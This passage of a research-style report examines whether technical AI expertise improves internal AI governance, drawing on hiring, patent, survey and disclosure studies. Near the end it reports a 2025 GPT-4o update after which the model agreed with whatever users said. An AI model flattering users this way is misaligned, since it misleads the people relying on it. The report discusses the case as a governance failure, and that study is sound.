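# Technical AI expertise and the quality of internal AI governance

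## What counts as AI expertise and as internal AI governance

Technical AI expertise is an organization's skill in building and studying artificial intelligence (AI). Internal AI governance consists of the rules, roles and checks by which an organization controls the AI it builds or uses. Banks, hospitals and government departments need some of both, as do frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. It is an open question whether organizations with strong AI researchers and engineers handle their AI more carefully than others do.

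There are roughly three views on how technical expertise affects internal AI governance. One is that expertise improves governance, because people who understand how a system fails are better able to prevent the failure. Another is that commercial pressure outweighs expertise, so a company in a hurry to release a product will disregard what its engineers know. The third is that expertise helps only where the experts, or an independent risk function (staff who check AI risks and do not report to the people building or selling the system), have the authority to act.

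No study so far appears to have tested the whole question directly. The existing evidence addresses parts of it and includes a hiring study by Ahmed and Jia, a study of banks by McLemore and Mihov, and the AI Safety Index, which rates leading AI companies. How much each source can show depends on what it counts as expertise and as governance.

### Measuring expertise

The most direct measure is the share of employees with AI skills. Companies rarely publish it, so economists reconstruct it from résumés. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used about 535 million employment profiles from the data company Cognism, together with 180 million US job postings. They did not start from a list of AI job titles. They took some 15,000 skills named in the postings and scored each by the company it keeps:

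score of a skill = (postings that require the skill and also name a core AI field) ÷ (all postings that require the skill)

The core fields are machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing and AI itself. TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scores 0.9, and Microsoft Office scores 0.003. A posting counts as AI-related when the average score of its required skills exceeds 0.1. An example posting in Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021), *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data*, lists eight required skills, with scores ranging from 1 for machine learning and 0.63 for text mining to 0 for communication skills. The average is 0.29, so the posting counts. A job on a résumé counts as AI-related if a skill scoring above 0.7 appears in its title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from the period of that job.

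The résumés cover about 64% of the US workforce as of 2018 and slightly over-represent skilled workers. Because people are slow to update their résumés, the 2024 paper stops at 2018, although its data run to July 2021. A more basic limit for studying governance is that an engineer who tunes advertising recommendations and a researcher who studies how models fail each count as one AI employee, though it is far from clear that they would have the same effect on how carefully a company works.

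Job postings are easier to get and more up to date, but they show whom a firm wants to hire, not whom it hired. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) therefore treats its posting counts as a proxy for hiring demand. Postings also miss staff who arrive when a firm buys another company, and about a third of them do not name the employer. Firms may overstate their AI activity on job sites to attract investors. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) addresses this concern by checking its text-based measures against patents, but that check leaves out startups with no patents, some of which may never apply for one. Still, Babina and colleagues found that résumés and postings gave closely matching pictures of listed US companies.

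Patents have the opposite bias. They capture frontier invention, which happens mostly in large firms and high-technology specialists, and miss whatever a firm keeps secret or leaves unprotected. *Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data* (Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues, 2026) compared Italian firms that file AI patents with firms that register trademarks for AI products. The trademark firms were a different and larger group. A study that relied on patents alone would record many companies that develop AI products as having no expertise.

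Secrecy makes research papers an even less reliable measure of expertise, because a laboratory that stops publishing still has its researchers. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which tracks how much AI developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. A drop in a company's paper count could mean either lost skill or a new publication policy.

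Some researchers look instead at technical directors, meaning board members with a background in engineering or computer science. This measure at least covers people with formal power, but it is weak evidence of expertise in the rest of the company. One director's old computer science degree reveals little about the company's engineers, and a board of lawyers may oversee an excellent laboratory.

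Most of these measures also suit organizations that build AI better than organizations that buy it. A bank that licenses a lending tool may employ few machine-learning engineers, but it still has to govern its choice of vendor, the contract terms, the staff who rely on the tool's output, and the checks for errors once the tool is running. A developer has to control training data, testing, security and the decision to release. Many organizations both build and buy AI, and skill at building a model does not necessarily carry over to supervising a purchased one.

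### Policy, practice and outcomes

*Artificial Intelligence Governance for Businesses* (2020) defines governance as the structure of rules, practices and processes that makes an organization's AI serve its strategies and objectives, including how the organization makes decisions and who makes them. By that definition alone, a company with reckless objectives would be well governed if its AI served them. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) also requires that the use of AI fit ethical principles, some of which come from outside the organization. This report uses the wider sense, so better governance here means governance that makes harm less likely, including harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

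Governance in this sense exists at three levels, and an organization can do well at one and badly at another. Written policy is the easiest to observe. Many businesses now have a policy on responsible AI, the common corporate and academic name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and accountability of AI systems. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, the share of businesses without one fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Frontier AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities.

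Working practice is the everyday work of assessing a system's risks before launch, approving or refusing it, monitoring it afterwards and responding when something goes wrong. It also includes whistleblowing, meaning whether an employee can report a problem over a manager's head without losing their job. The same survey's results on practice are less encouraging. In 2025, 44% of respondents considered autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, and 29% were actively mitigating it. The share of organizations that rated their own incident response as excellent fell from 28% to 18% in the same year that policies spread. Responses may have got worse, incidents may have got harder, or managers may have become more candid. Whatever the reason, the spread of policies is poor evidence that practice improved. Researchers call a gap between announced policy and actual conduct decoupling.

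*Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) measures governance practice in more detail, using a questionnaire answered by senior managers at 351 organizations. The questionnaire covers the reporting line of the most senior AI governance role, the staff supporting it, and mechanisms such as risk assessments, audits and incident reporting. It also grades decision rights, the formal power to approve, delay or stop an AI system. The four grades, from highest to lowest, are the power to approve or veto a system, an advisory role, a role limited to documentation and compliance, and a symbolic role. Many of the organizations used AI with no formal governance role, and existing roles often lacked authority and resources. The sample is not representative, because the researchers looked for organizations with visible AI activity, including public statements on responsible AI and job advertisements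 for governance staff, then asked respondents to pass the survey on. If anything, this probably makes governance look more common than it is.

The purpose of governance is to improve outcomes, which are also the hardest part of it to measure. They are usually measured by counting AI incidents, events in which an AI system directly or indirectly harmed health, rights, property, infrastructure or the environment. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Most of that gap must come from how the incidents are collected. Stanford HAI also notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, so a famous company will have more entries than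 an obscure one for the same conduct. Incident counts also depend on luck, because a careless organization can go years without a serious accident, particularly if such accidents are rare.

### Prediction, cause and exposure

Suppose a study found that companies with more AI experts had better governance. Expertise would then predict governance, which is enough for an insurer deciding which clients to inspect. But a board deciding whether to hire fifty machine-learning engineers to make its products safer needs to know whether expertise causes better governance. That is, would the same company, otherwise unchanged, govern its AI better with the engineers than without them?

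The usual obstacle is a confounder, a third factor that affects both expertise and governance and can make them seem linked. Firm size and money are the obvious candidates. Babina and colleagues found that AI hiring grew faster in firms that were already larger and held more cash. Larger firms also expect to spend more on responsible AI. In the McKinsey survey, 41% of organizations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on it, while most of those with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Large firms would therefore tend to have more experts and more governance even if neither affected the other.

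Regulation can do the same, since a bank under close supervision may need both modelers and controls. Only 12% of surveyed organizations reported that no regulation or standard influenced their responsible AI decisions. Public scrutiny is another confounder, because a well-known company attracts talented applicants, faces pressure to publish policies, and has its failures reported in the press.

Causation may also run in reverse. Researchers who care about safety may choose employers that already take it seriously, in which case good governance attracts expertise. Or a company may hire experts after an embarrassing failure, which would make expertise seem linked to bad outcomes.

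Some of these problems can be avoided. To test whether AI staff make firms grow, Babina and colleagues used the fact that certain universities were strong in AI research before businesses took much interest in it. Firms that already recruited from those universities later found it easier to hire AI graduates. Their advantage came from old hiring habits rather than plans for AI, so a hidden third factor is a less likely explanation for the growth that followed. The same design could be used to study governance, but extra AI graduates give a firm more AI as well as more expertise, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

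That second effect concerns exposure: how much AI an organization runs and how much could go wrong with it. Take two invented firms.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 200 | 20 |
| Incidents in a year | 10 | 2 |
| Incidents per 100 systems | 5 | 10 |

Firm A has five times as many incidents as firm B but half as many per system. The rate is the fairer comparison of how carefully each firm treats a given system, but it can still mislead. One incident fewer at firm B would make the rates equal, and a difference of one incident in a year could easily be chance. If firm A's systems mostly summarize meetings while firm B's decide who gets a loan, the rates treat very different systems as equivalent. And if firm A records every incident while firm B notices only half, firm B's true rate is 20 incidents per 100 systems.

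Exposure differs from the other complications because it is partly a result of expertise. Babina and colleagues found that firms that hired more AI staff later registered more trademarks and product patents. So expertise could lower the number of incidents per system and still raise the total. The rate, with some allowance for the stakes, is the better measure of whether experts are careful, while the total is the better measure of how much harm an organization does.

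### Why maturity indices do not settle the question

An existing index of corporate "AI maturity" cannot be used to test whether high-scoring companies are also well governed if the index already includes governance. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) scores companies from 0 to 10 on six dimensions, chiefly to help investors judge how much a company could gain from AI. In the survey version, one of these dimensions, Organizational AI Capability, is the simple average of four answers about AI leadership and governance structure, the density of AI talent, responsible AI practices, and the fit between AI and corporate strategy.

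Because the index is an average, it can give the same score to two companies that one would want to tell apart. A company that scores 9 for talent, 1 for responsible AI, 3 for governance structure and 7 for strategy averages 5. So does a company that scores 1 for talent, 9 for responsible AI, 7 for governance structure and 3 for strategy.

Averaging can also create a correlation by itself. If the four answers were unrelated across companies and equally spread out, the average would still have a correlation of 0.5 with the talent score, because talent is a quarter of the average. The published scores, which are based on public sources, combine the same elements. JPMorgan Chase receives 8.8 on this dimension, based on evidence that includes both its 2,000 AI staff and governance by a chief data and analytics officer. Zions Bancorporation, a regional bank that buys its lending AI from a vendor,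 receives 4.2, in part because it has no public AI governance framework. Because expertise and governance both went into the scores, the gap between the banks cannot show that the two are associated.

Across the 14 companies that Barr scored, the full index has a correlation of 0.88 with the share of job postings that call for AI skills. This is reasonable support for using the index to measure AI adoption, but it is a problem for using it to measure governance, because the index so closely follows a standard measure of expertise.

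The remedy is to measure expertise and governance separately from the start. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) did this with a different pair of variables, leaving patents out of its measure of AI capability because the other variable already relied on them. A researcher could do something similar with Barr's questionnaire by comparing each company's answer on talent with its answers on governance structure and responsible AI, and ignoring the average.

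## The case that technical expertise improves governance

The three main arguments that technical expertise improves governance are that experts notice failures other people miss, that firms doing their own research can make better use of outside safety research, and that AI scientists are scarce enough to demand responsible conduct as a condition of taking a job. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) provides the main statistical evidence, comparing companies' job advertisements with their published AI principles. Companies can publish principles and then ignore them, so surveys of their actual practices also matter.

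### How experts could make a company more careful

Ahmed and Jia argue that AI scientists understand the technology deeply and are often the first to notice its risks. They cite a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru found this disparity, which a customer checking only overall accuracy would have missed, by assembling photographs balanced by sex and skin color and counting the errors for each group separately.

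Companies report a shortage of this kind of knowledge. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review (BCG, 2022), 54% of respondents named a lack of responsible AI expertise and talent as a key challenge, and 53% named a lack of training or knowledge among staff. In McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, 51% named knowledge and training gaps as a barrier, while 40% named regulatory uncertainty.

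*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and came to a similar conclusion. Awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more routine, but practitioners often still lacked the expertise, training and organizational support to do it well. About two thirds of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of whether hiring more experts would help. The missing expertise is also fairly specific. A strong machine-learning engineer may never have audited a system for bias, so a company could employ hundreds of such engineers and still report a shortage of this expertise.

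The second argument is that a firm needs people who already know a field to make use of new work in it. Management researchers call a firm's ability to recognize, take in and apply useful outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. Suppose a university group publishes a test for whether a language model will reveal private information from its training data. A company with researchers in that area could judge whether the test suits its own models and quickly adopt it. A company without them might never hear of the test, or might run it badly and miss a problem. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, 2024) argues that a firm raises its absorptive capacity by doing responsible AI research itself, though most AI firms do little of it.

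Absorptive capacity may matter more in AI than in most industries. According to Ahmed and Jia, companies now lead basic AI research because they have the data and computing power, while universities still do most of the research on responsible AI. If so, the companies that build the most advanced systems depend on outsiders for much of what is known about AI's harms. Ahmed and Jia expect academic concerns to reach companies through papers that company scientists write with academics and through those scientists' doctoral training.

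Ahmed and Jia favor the bargaining argument. A doctorate takes five or six years, so the supply of AI scientists cannot quickly catch up with demand. In 2015 Uber hired 50 scientists away from Carnegie Mellon University, and by 2018 AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. People with that many options can ask not only for money but also for freedom to publish and limits on how their employer uses their work. Palantir's chief executive admitted losing some favorite employees over a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. Responsible AI needs staff, slows down products and can rule out profitable contracts, but a company that depends heavily on AI scientists may accept principles that its managers would rather do without.

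This argument assumes that scientists are hard to replace, but not that managers understand or care about the risks of AI. If a company could easily replace its scientists, they would lose their leverage however much they knew. Scientists would also have to use their leverage to improve governance rather than to get higher pay or more computing power.

### Which companies publish AI principles

To test the bargaining argument, Ahmed and Jia began with 1,826 firms that had at least one AI patent. They then added firms that had posted at least five AI job advertisements in 2019, for a total of 8,734. Six research assistants searched the web for each firm's responsible AI principles. They accepted only official pages in English and used the Internet Archive to find when each page first appeared. They found principles at 125 firms, published from 2018 through 2022. The 86 sets from listed companies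 were very similar to each other and mainly covered privacy, transparency, fairness and bias.

Ahmed and Jia measured expertise by the number of AI job advertisements that required a PhD. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with one factor while others stay fixed, and controlled for employees, revenue, research spending, patents and industry. This left 496 firms, because many of the others had no public accounts. The table shows how the odds of having principles change with a one-unit increase in each measure. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

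| Measure | Change in odds | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI job ads requiring a PhD | +22% | 0.004 |
| Deep learning ads requiring a PhD | +22% | 0.016 |
| Other AI ads requiring a PhD | +6% | 0.576 |
| AI research papers | +30% | 0.001 |
| Papers written with universities | +28% | below 0.001 |
| Recruitment from universities strong in responsible AI research | +19% | 0.083 |
| AI patents | about 0 | 0.700 |

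Scientists were scarcest in deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. Advertisements for deep learning scientists predicted whether a company adopted principles, while other AI advertisements did not, as the bargaining argument implies. Patents did not predict adoption either, which also fits the argument. People who invent patentable AI systems understand the technology too, but Ahmed and Jia do not think they campaign for responsible AI as research scientists do. If technical knowledge were enough to make a company adopt principles, patents should have predicted adoption as well.

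The study supports a narrow claim about companies that want research scientists, not the broad claim that any technical skill leads to better governance. Ahmed and Jia draw the same distinction. In their view, for governance to improve, the scientists have to advocate responsible AI and have enough influence for the company to listen.

Some of the contrasts in the table are weaker than they look. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.08 for the deep learning coefficient (0.197) and about 0.11 for the other AI coefficient (0.060). If the two estimates were independent, the gap between them would be about one standard error of the difference, which could easily be due to chance. The result for university training is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

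Both university measures also partly reflect how much research a firm does. Ahmed and Jia scored each university by the ratio of its responsible AI research to its conventional AI research, and used the scores to weight the number of AI scientists a firm recruited. A firm that hires more scientists will therefore tend to get a higher value, whatever their training. Similarly, a firm that publishes more papers will usually publish more with academics. The regressions for these two measures did not control for the total number of AI scientists sought or AI papers published, so they cannot separate the influence of universities from the amount of research a firm does.

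Another result suggests a confounder. In the university regressions, demand for PhD scientists outside AI also predicted whether a company had AI principles, with odds 11% to 15% higher per unit. A company has no obvious reason to publish AI principles to appeal to scientists who don't work on AI. Research-heavy companies may publish more policies of every kind, perhaps because they are better known or have larger legal and communications departments. Controlling for research spending and number of employees should remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

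### What 22% higher odds amounts to

How to interpret the result depends on what a "unit" is. Ahmed and Jia describe their hiring measure as the logarithm of the number of job advertisements, averaged over three years, so by that description one more unit means about 2.7 times as many advertisements.

However, their summary statistics do not fit the description. The highest value for AI scientists is 17.1, which would mean that one company posted about 27 million advertisements a year for AI scientists with PhDs. The highest value for patents outside AI is 27.2, or about 640 billion patents a year. The numbers make sense if they are sums of three yearly logarithms instead of averages. The maximums would then be roughly 300 advertisements and 8,600 patents a year, both plausible for a very large technology company. In that case, a one-unit increase means about 40% more advertisements in each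 of the three years, and the link between hiring and principles is stronger than the description implies.

Odds are also easy to mistake for probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Of the 8,734 firms, 125 had principles:

probability = 125 ÷ 8,734 = 1.43%

odds = 125 ÷ 8,609 = 0.0145

odds after one more unit of hiring = 0.0145 × 1.22 = 0.0177

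new probability = 0.0177 ÷ 1.0177 = 1.74%

That is about three more firms in every thousand. The increase is larger if the starting probability is higher. Among the 1,828 firms in the summary statistics, 4.65% had principles.

| Change of one unit | Starting from 1.43% | Starting from 4.65% |
|---|---|---|
| AI research hiring (odds +22%) | 1.74% | 5.62% |
| Papers with universities (odds +28%) | 1.82% | 5.88% |
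| University training (odds +19%) | 1.70% | 5.49% |

The 496 firms in the regressions probably had an even higher starting adoption rate, since large listed companies are more likely to publish principles. But even if all of the roughly 85 adopters among the 1,828 firms were in this smaller group, its rate would be 17%, and one more unit of hiring would raise it only to about 20%.

These are small changes, but some companies are many units apart. The average value for AI research hiring is 0.65, so most firms must have posted few or no such advertisements. If the estimated relationship held over the whole range, a firm at the maximum of 17.1 would have about 32 times the odds of an otherwise identical firm at zero. The finding therefore matters mostly for a small number of heavy recruiters. Those companies also tend to attract the most attention from journalists, politicians and campaigners,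 and the regressions do not measure that attention.

Ahmed and Jia acknowledge that doing AI research might make a company more aware of possible harms, without any bargaining. To check this, they added AI publications to the deep learning regression. Job advertisements still predicted principles and publications no longer did, which they take as support for bargaining. It is some support, but companies that publish a lot of AI research also recruit a lot of AI researchers, and a regression on 496 firms, few of which have principles, cannot separate the two very reliably. The distinction matters because awareness should last if AI scientists become easier to hire, while their bargaining power would not.

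The paper, dated January 2024, is a working paper, and no journal version appears to have followed.

### Whether principles change practice

One objection is that principles are only words. This is a particular problem for the bargaining argument, because a company that publishes principles to please recruits may do nothing more once they are satisfied. A responsible AI adviser quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* said, "Companies define principles based on what they're already doing." The article adds that few companies define who is responsible for carrying the principles out.

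Still, companies sometimes give up potential business over their principles. Ahmed and Jia point to Google, which withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in October 2018, citing a conflict with its new AI principles, though it later reversed course on military work. The withdrawal followed employee protests over an earlier Pentagon project. This largely fits the bargaining mechanism Ahmed and Jia describe, but it is one case at a company whose engineers were unusually well organized.

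"Ethics washing" is the use of ethical language as a cover for business as usual. According to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, publishing high-level principles is ethics washing only if the company does not turn them into regular practice. So nobody can identify decoupling by reading the principles, and a count of published principles, like Ahmed and Jia's, includes both sincere and empty ones.

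The broadest data on ordinary companies come from the AI Company Data Initiative, which collects what companies disclose about their AI. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers the initiative's data on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. About 44% publicly communicate an AI strategy, and 40% report oversight of AI by the board or a committee. Far fewer report more specific commitments. Only 13% align their strategy with a formal governance framework, and 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. About 72% report no AI impact assessment of any kind. While 31% claim to have AI training programs, only 12% offer structured training with comprehensive coverage.

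Data policies follow the same pattern. Altiorem's summary of the findings, *Responsible AI in practice*, reports that 24% of companies with an AI strategy have policies for evaluating the quality of training data, which is about 10% of all the companies in the data. Around one in five report a policy for sharing data with outside AI providers.

These numbers are consistent with widespread decoupling, but they measure what companies disclose. A company that tests its AI carefully without disclosing it looks the same as one that does no testing. Companies have more reason to announce a strategy than to describe an internal control, so some of the gap may reflect what investors like to read. Embedding Project's *Responsible AI in practice*, another summary, reports that AI maturity also varies considerably between industries. This variation is not yet evidence about expertise, because industries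 differ in regulation and AI use as well as technical skill.

Surveys of managers find a similar gap, although they have a different weakness, because respondents assess their own organizations. BCG's latest survey with MIT Sloan Management Review, completed in 2025, had 1,221 respondents in 70 countries. The share implementing responsible AI had risen from 52% in 2022 to 85%, but the share with a fully mature program had risen only from 16% to 25%. Many organizations had written policies and provided basic training but had done much less testing and evaluation, the work that most obviously needs technical experts. BCG sells advice and tools for responsible AI, so it has an interest in finding programs inadequate, but the gap it found is similar to the one in the disclosure data.

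The BCG survey also asked who primarily held each organization to account for its use of AI. About 87% of respondents named someone inside the organization, and 7.5% named external regulators. Technical staff could therefore have an influence, but BCG mentions boards and customer feedback, not engineers, as the sources of pressure.

None of these surveys compares organizations with more and less technical talent. *Doing versus Saying* (Bughin, 2024), later published in the journal *AI & Society* (Bughin, 2025), comes closer. In it, Jacques Bughin, a management professor and former McKinsey director, examined how far large global companies had put responsible AI initiatives into practice and what distinguished the companies that had gone further.

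Bughin found that only a small group of companies had extensively built responsible AI into their operations. A company's AI capabilities, which Bughin treats as a combination of data quality, AI architecture and talent, were strongly associated with responsible AI at every stage from design to scaling. This association is better evidence for the expertise view than a count of principles, because it extends to implementation. Bughin also found that social pressure encouraged companies to design responsible AI policies but not to implement them, while competitive pressure had the opposite effect. If demands from scientists work like other social pressure, Ahmed and Jia's result may be mostly about design. But scientists work inside the company and can see whether it keeps its promises, which outside campaigners usually cannot.

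Bughin's result is hard to interpret because it bundles talent with data and systems. A bank that wants to know whether its lending model treats two groups differently needs records of who applied, what the model recommended and who repaid. An ordinary analyst could do much of the work with good records, but even an excellent one could do very little without them. Talent may therefore help only in combination with good data and systems, or it may contribute little to the association. Well-managed companies may also have better talent, data, systems and governance.

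Bughin's *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (2023), in the Network Readiness Index, gives more detail about what looks like the same survey. The survey covered more than 1,500 large companies in 10 countries. About 80% had started some trustworthy AI work, but the average company used four of the ten practices in the survey, and only 2% used all ten. Companies that had spent more on AI and had more uses for it also used more of these practices. This could be an effect of expertise or of exposure, since a company with many AI systems has more to govern and more reason to write rules.

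The same survey found that high-tech companies were not ahead of other sectors. This weakens the case that expertise improves governance, because high-tech companies presumably have more AI specialists than most. Stricter regulation of banks, insurers and healthcare companies may make up for their having fewer specialists. If so, regulation affects practice about as much as the difference in expertise does.

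There is other evidence that technical ability can get ahead of governance. A 2021 BCG survey found that fewer than half of the organizations using AI at scale had responsible AI capabilities to match. *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025) examined ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and found significant gaps between stated principles and practice. The companies behind these chatbots are among the most technically capable in the world, so even a great deal of expertise is not enough to close the gap. Whether expertise narrows it is unclear, because the study had no comparison group of less expert companies.

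*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) lists commercial incentives, suppression of employees' concerns and weak authority as the plausible explanations for gaps between principles and practice in commercial technology companies, but not lack of technical knowledge. If these explanations are right, hiring another expert would help mainly where the expert can speak freely and be heard, or where the company does not yet know about the problem.

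### Whether careful companies attract experts

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, found some evidence that governance can come first and experts follow, the reverse of the order assumed so far. They studied large US companies in the S&P 500 from 2011 to 2021, excluding financial firms and firms without patents. They measured top managers' attention to responsible AI by searching transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for 480 related terms. They then compared this attention with the share of employees who had AI skills, using the résumé data of Babina and colleagues.

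Xiong and colleagues report that companies whose managers had discussed responsible AI later expanded their AI workforce faster than other companies. The link was positive for all five versions of the staffing measure, significant at the 5% level for two of them and only at the 10% level for the other three. They suggest that managers who take responsible AI seriously spend money on people who can carry it out, such as data scientists and AI ethicists.

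The staffing measure makes this result harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues use the coefficient of variation of the AI-skilled share (its standard deviation divided by its mean), adjusted for industry. This measures how much the share fluctuates, not whether it rises, so a company that dismissed half its AI staff would also have a high value. They also apply the statistic to research spending, where they treat a high value as a sign of risk. AI staffing was generally growing in this period, so most of the variation was probably growth, but the measure can't confirm this.

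The measure of attention is also rather loose, because one mention of the responsible use of AI was enough to count. Managers met this standard in about 36% of company-years, which seems high for a period that began in 2011, seven years before the earliest principles in Ahmed and Jia's collection. Some of the 480 terms may have matched general talk about privacy, fairness or transparency. Remarks to investors are also a kind of announcement, so they carry the same risk of decoupling as published principles.

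Xiong and colleagues took several steps to rule out other explanations for their main finding, that attention to responsible AI is followed by more patents. These included comparing similar companies and running a check that used earlier years of attention. But these steps do not show whether attention caused the change in staffing. A company about to invest heavily in AI may well talk about responsible AI and hire AI staff for the same reason.

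Reverse causation is still a serious possibility in Ahmed and Jia's study. Suppose a company's leaders become worried about biased AI in 2016. They advertise for AI scientists in 2017 and 2018, and the new staff help to write principles that the company publishes in 2019. The leaders' concern caused both the hiring and the principles, but in the data the hiring comes first, just as it would if the scientists had bargained for the principles. Measuring job advertisements over the previous three years cannot distinguish between these explanations.

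The bargaining argument involves causation in both directions, because principles that attract scientists leave a company with more of them. Ahmed and Jia reduce this problem by counting the scientists a company seeks instead of those it already employs. However, a company may have many job advertisements because it has trouble filling the positions.

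## The case that commercial pressure outweighs expertise

A company's experts may be right about the risks of an AI system and still have little effect on what the company does with it. One reason is that testing a model, fixing its faults and protecting it against theft can take weeks or months, and the company earns nothing from the product in the meantime. Waiting costs more if rivals don't wait too, because customers can get a similar product elsewhere and may not come back. The engineers best able to find the faults are also often the ones building the product, so safety work takes their time away from the next release.

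None of this requires anyone to be ignorant of the risks. A company that cared only about its own profits would delay a release when

chance of a serious failure × harm it would do × share of the harm the company would pay for > cost of the delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure would do $10 billion of harm, the company would pay for 20% of it, and delaying release to remove the fault would cost $500 million. The company will wait only if it puts the chance of failure above 25%. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would wait at anything above 5%. Between 5% and 25%, a better estimate of the risk makes no difference. If experts find that the chance is 15% rather than 6%, the company still releases the product.

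Expertise can still matter in this example. The experts might find that the chance is 30%, which would be enough to stop the release, or they might fix the fault in a week, so that waiting would cost the company little. Real companies also have leaders and staff who care about preventing harm for its own sake. So whether pressure outweighs expertise depends on how often a risk is large enough to worry the experts but too small to change the company's plans.

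Dataversity's *There's an AI Governance Divide*, an article about the 2025 AI Governance Survey, reports that nearly 45% of respondents named pressure to move quickly as the main obstacle to governing AI. Among technical leaders, it was 56%. The 45% presumably includes the technical leaders, so the figure for everyone else must be lower. We would expect this if the people who understand the work best also feel they have too little time to do it properly. But technical leaders were also almost twice as likely to be pursuing several uses of AI, so they may simply have more deadlines.

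The article is a weak source. It gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question, and one of its other statistics can't be right as written. It says that 48% of organizations fail to monitor their AI systems and that this "drops" to 9% among small firms, which would mean small firms monitor more, but it cites the figures to show that they monitor less. The BCG and McKinsey surveys also found something different, with more than half of respondents naming gaps in expertise or training, though an organization can be short of both time and skill.

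### What companies ask their experts to study

Companies' published research gives some idea of how they use their expertise. Ahmed, Amit Das, Kirsten Martin and Kawshik Banerjee collected 679,919 papers on all subjects that 1,771 companies with AI patents published from 2010 to 2022. In the study's January 2026 revision, 519 of these companies had published AI research, and 34.5% of those had published any on responsible AI. The other 340 or so knew enough to publish on AI but had published nothing on its ethical, social or legal effects.

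The pattern also holds among the 100 companies with the most AI papers. They were comparable to 100 leading universities in conventional AI research, but on average they produced less research on responsible AI. IBM, Google and Microsoft were among the exceptions. From 2018 to 2022, the share of papers with an industry author rose from 29% to 37% at ten leading conventional AI conferences, but stayed between about 20% and 23% at three leading responsible AI conferences.

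The topics that companies research may also reflect commercial pressure. Ahmed's team compared 391 responsible AI papers written only by company researchers with 10,408 written only by academics. Company researchers concentrated on technical subjects, such as explaining a model's output and making algorithms fair, and wrote less about human rights and environmental harm. Commercial incentives could produce this pattern, since a bank is more likely to buy a lending model that it can explain to its regulator. The pattern could also come from a lack of relevant expertise, if the research staff are mostly computer scientists, with few lawyers or social scientists.

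Ahmed and his coauthors also examined about 32 million citations from patents to research papers and found that industry patents seldom cite responsible AI research. An IBM patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots is one exception. But patents are a poor measure of caution, because a company that tests its lending model for bias, or decides not to sell it, has not invented anything and so has no patent that could cite the research.

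The data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they miss nearly all the work on the safety of today's general-purpose models. They also leave out companies' unpublished work, which probably includes most tests of unreleased products. Errors in classifying the papers are a smaller concern. People who checked 500 papers found that the software had classified 92.4% of them correctly. A 7.6% error rate could matter for a category this rare, but a keyword search and a separate language model gave similar results.

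The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) summarizes a review by Ilan Strauss and colleagues of 9,439 papers that five leading AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities. But 96% of the corporate safety work concerned matters that arise before release, such as benchmark tests and alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend). The other 4% dealt with misinformation, medical or financial harm, copyright and other problems that may appear only when people use the product.

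Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down the harms of products they already sell. The companies also control the usage data, so outsiders can't easily do the research instead. However, the 4% is a share of papers, and a company might monitor its products closely without writing papers about it.

The main example cited for this view is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in spring 2025, after which users complained that it agreed with whatever they said. By its own account, OpenAI had given more weight to favorable results from user tests than to the impressions of its expert testers. It also had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of its release process. The AI Disclosures Project blames competition for market share, in a post that also quotes the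 AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers the update an honest technical mistake. In either case, OpenAI already employed people who understood this kind of problem. It is less clear whether the company overrode its testers to save time or because it trusted its user tests too much.

### How the leading companies changed their promises

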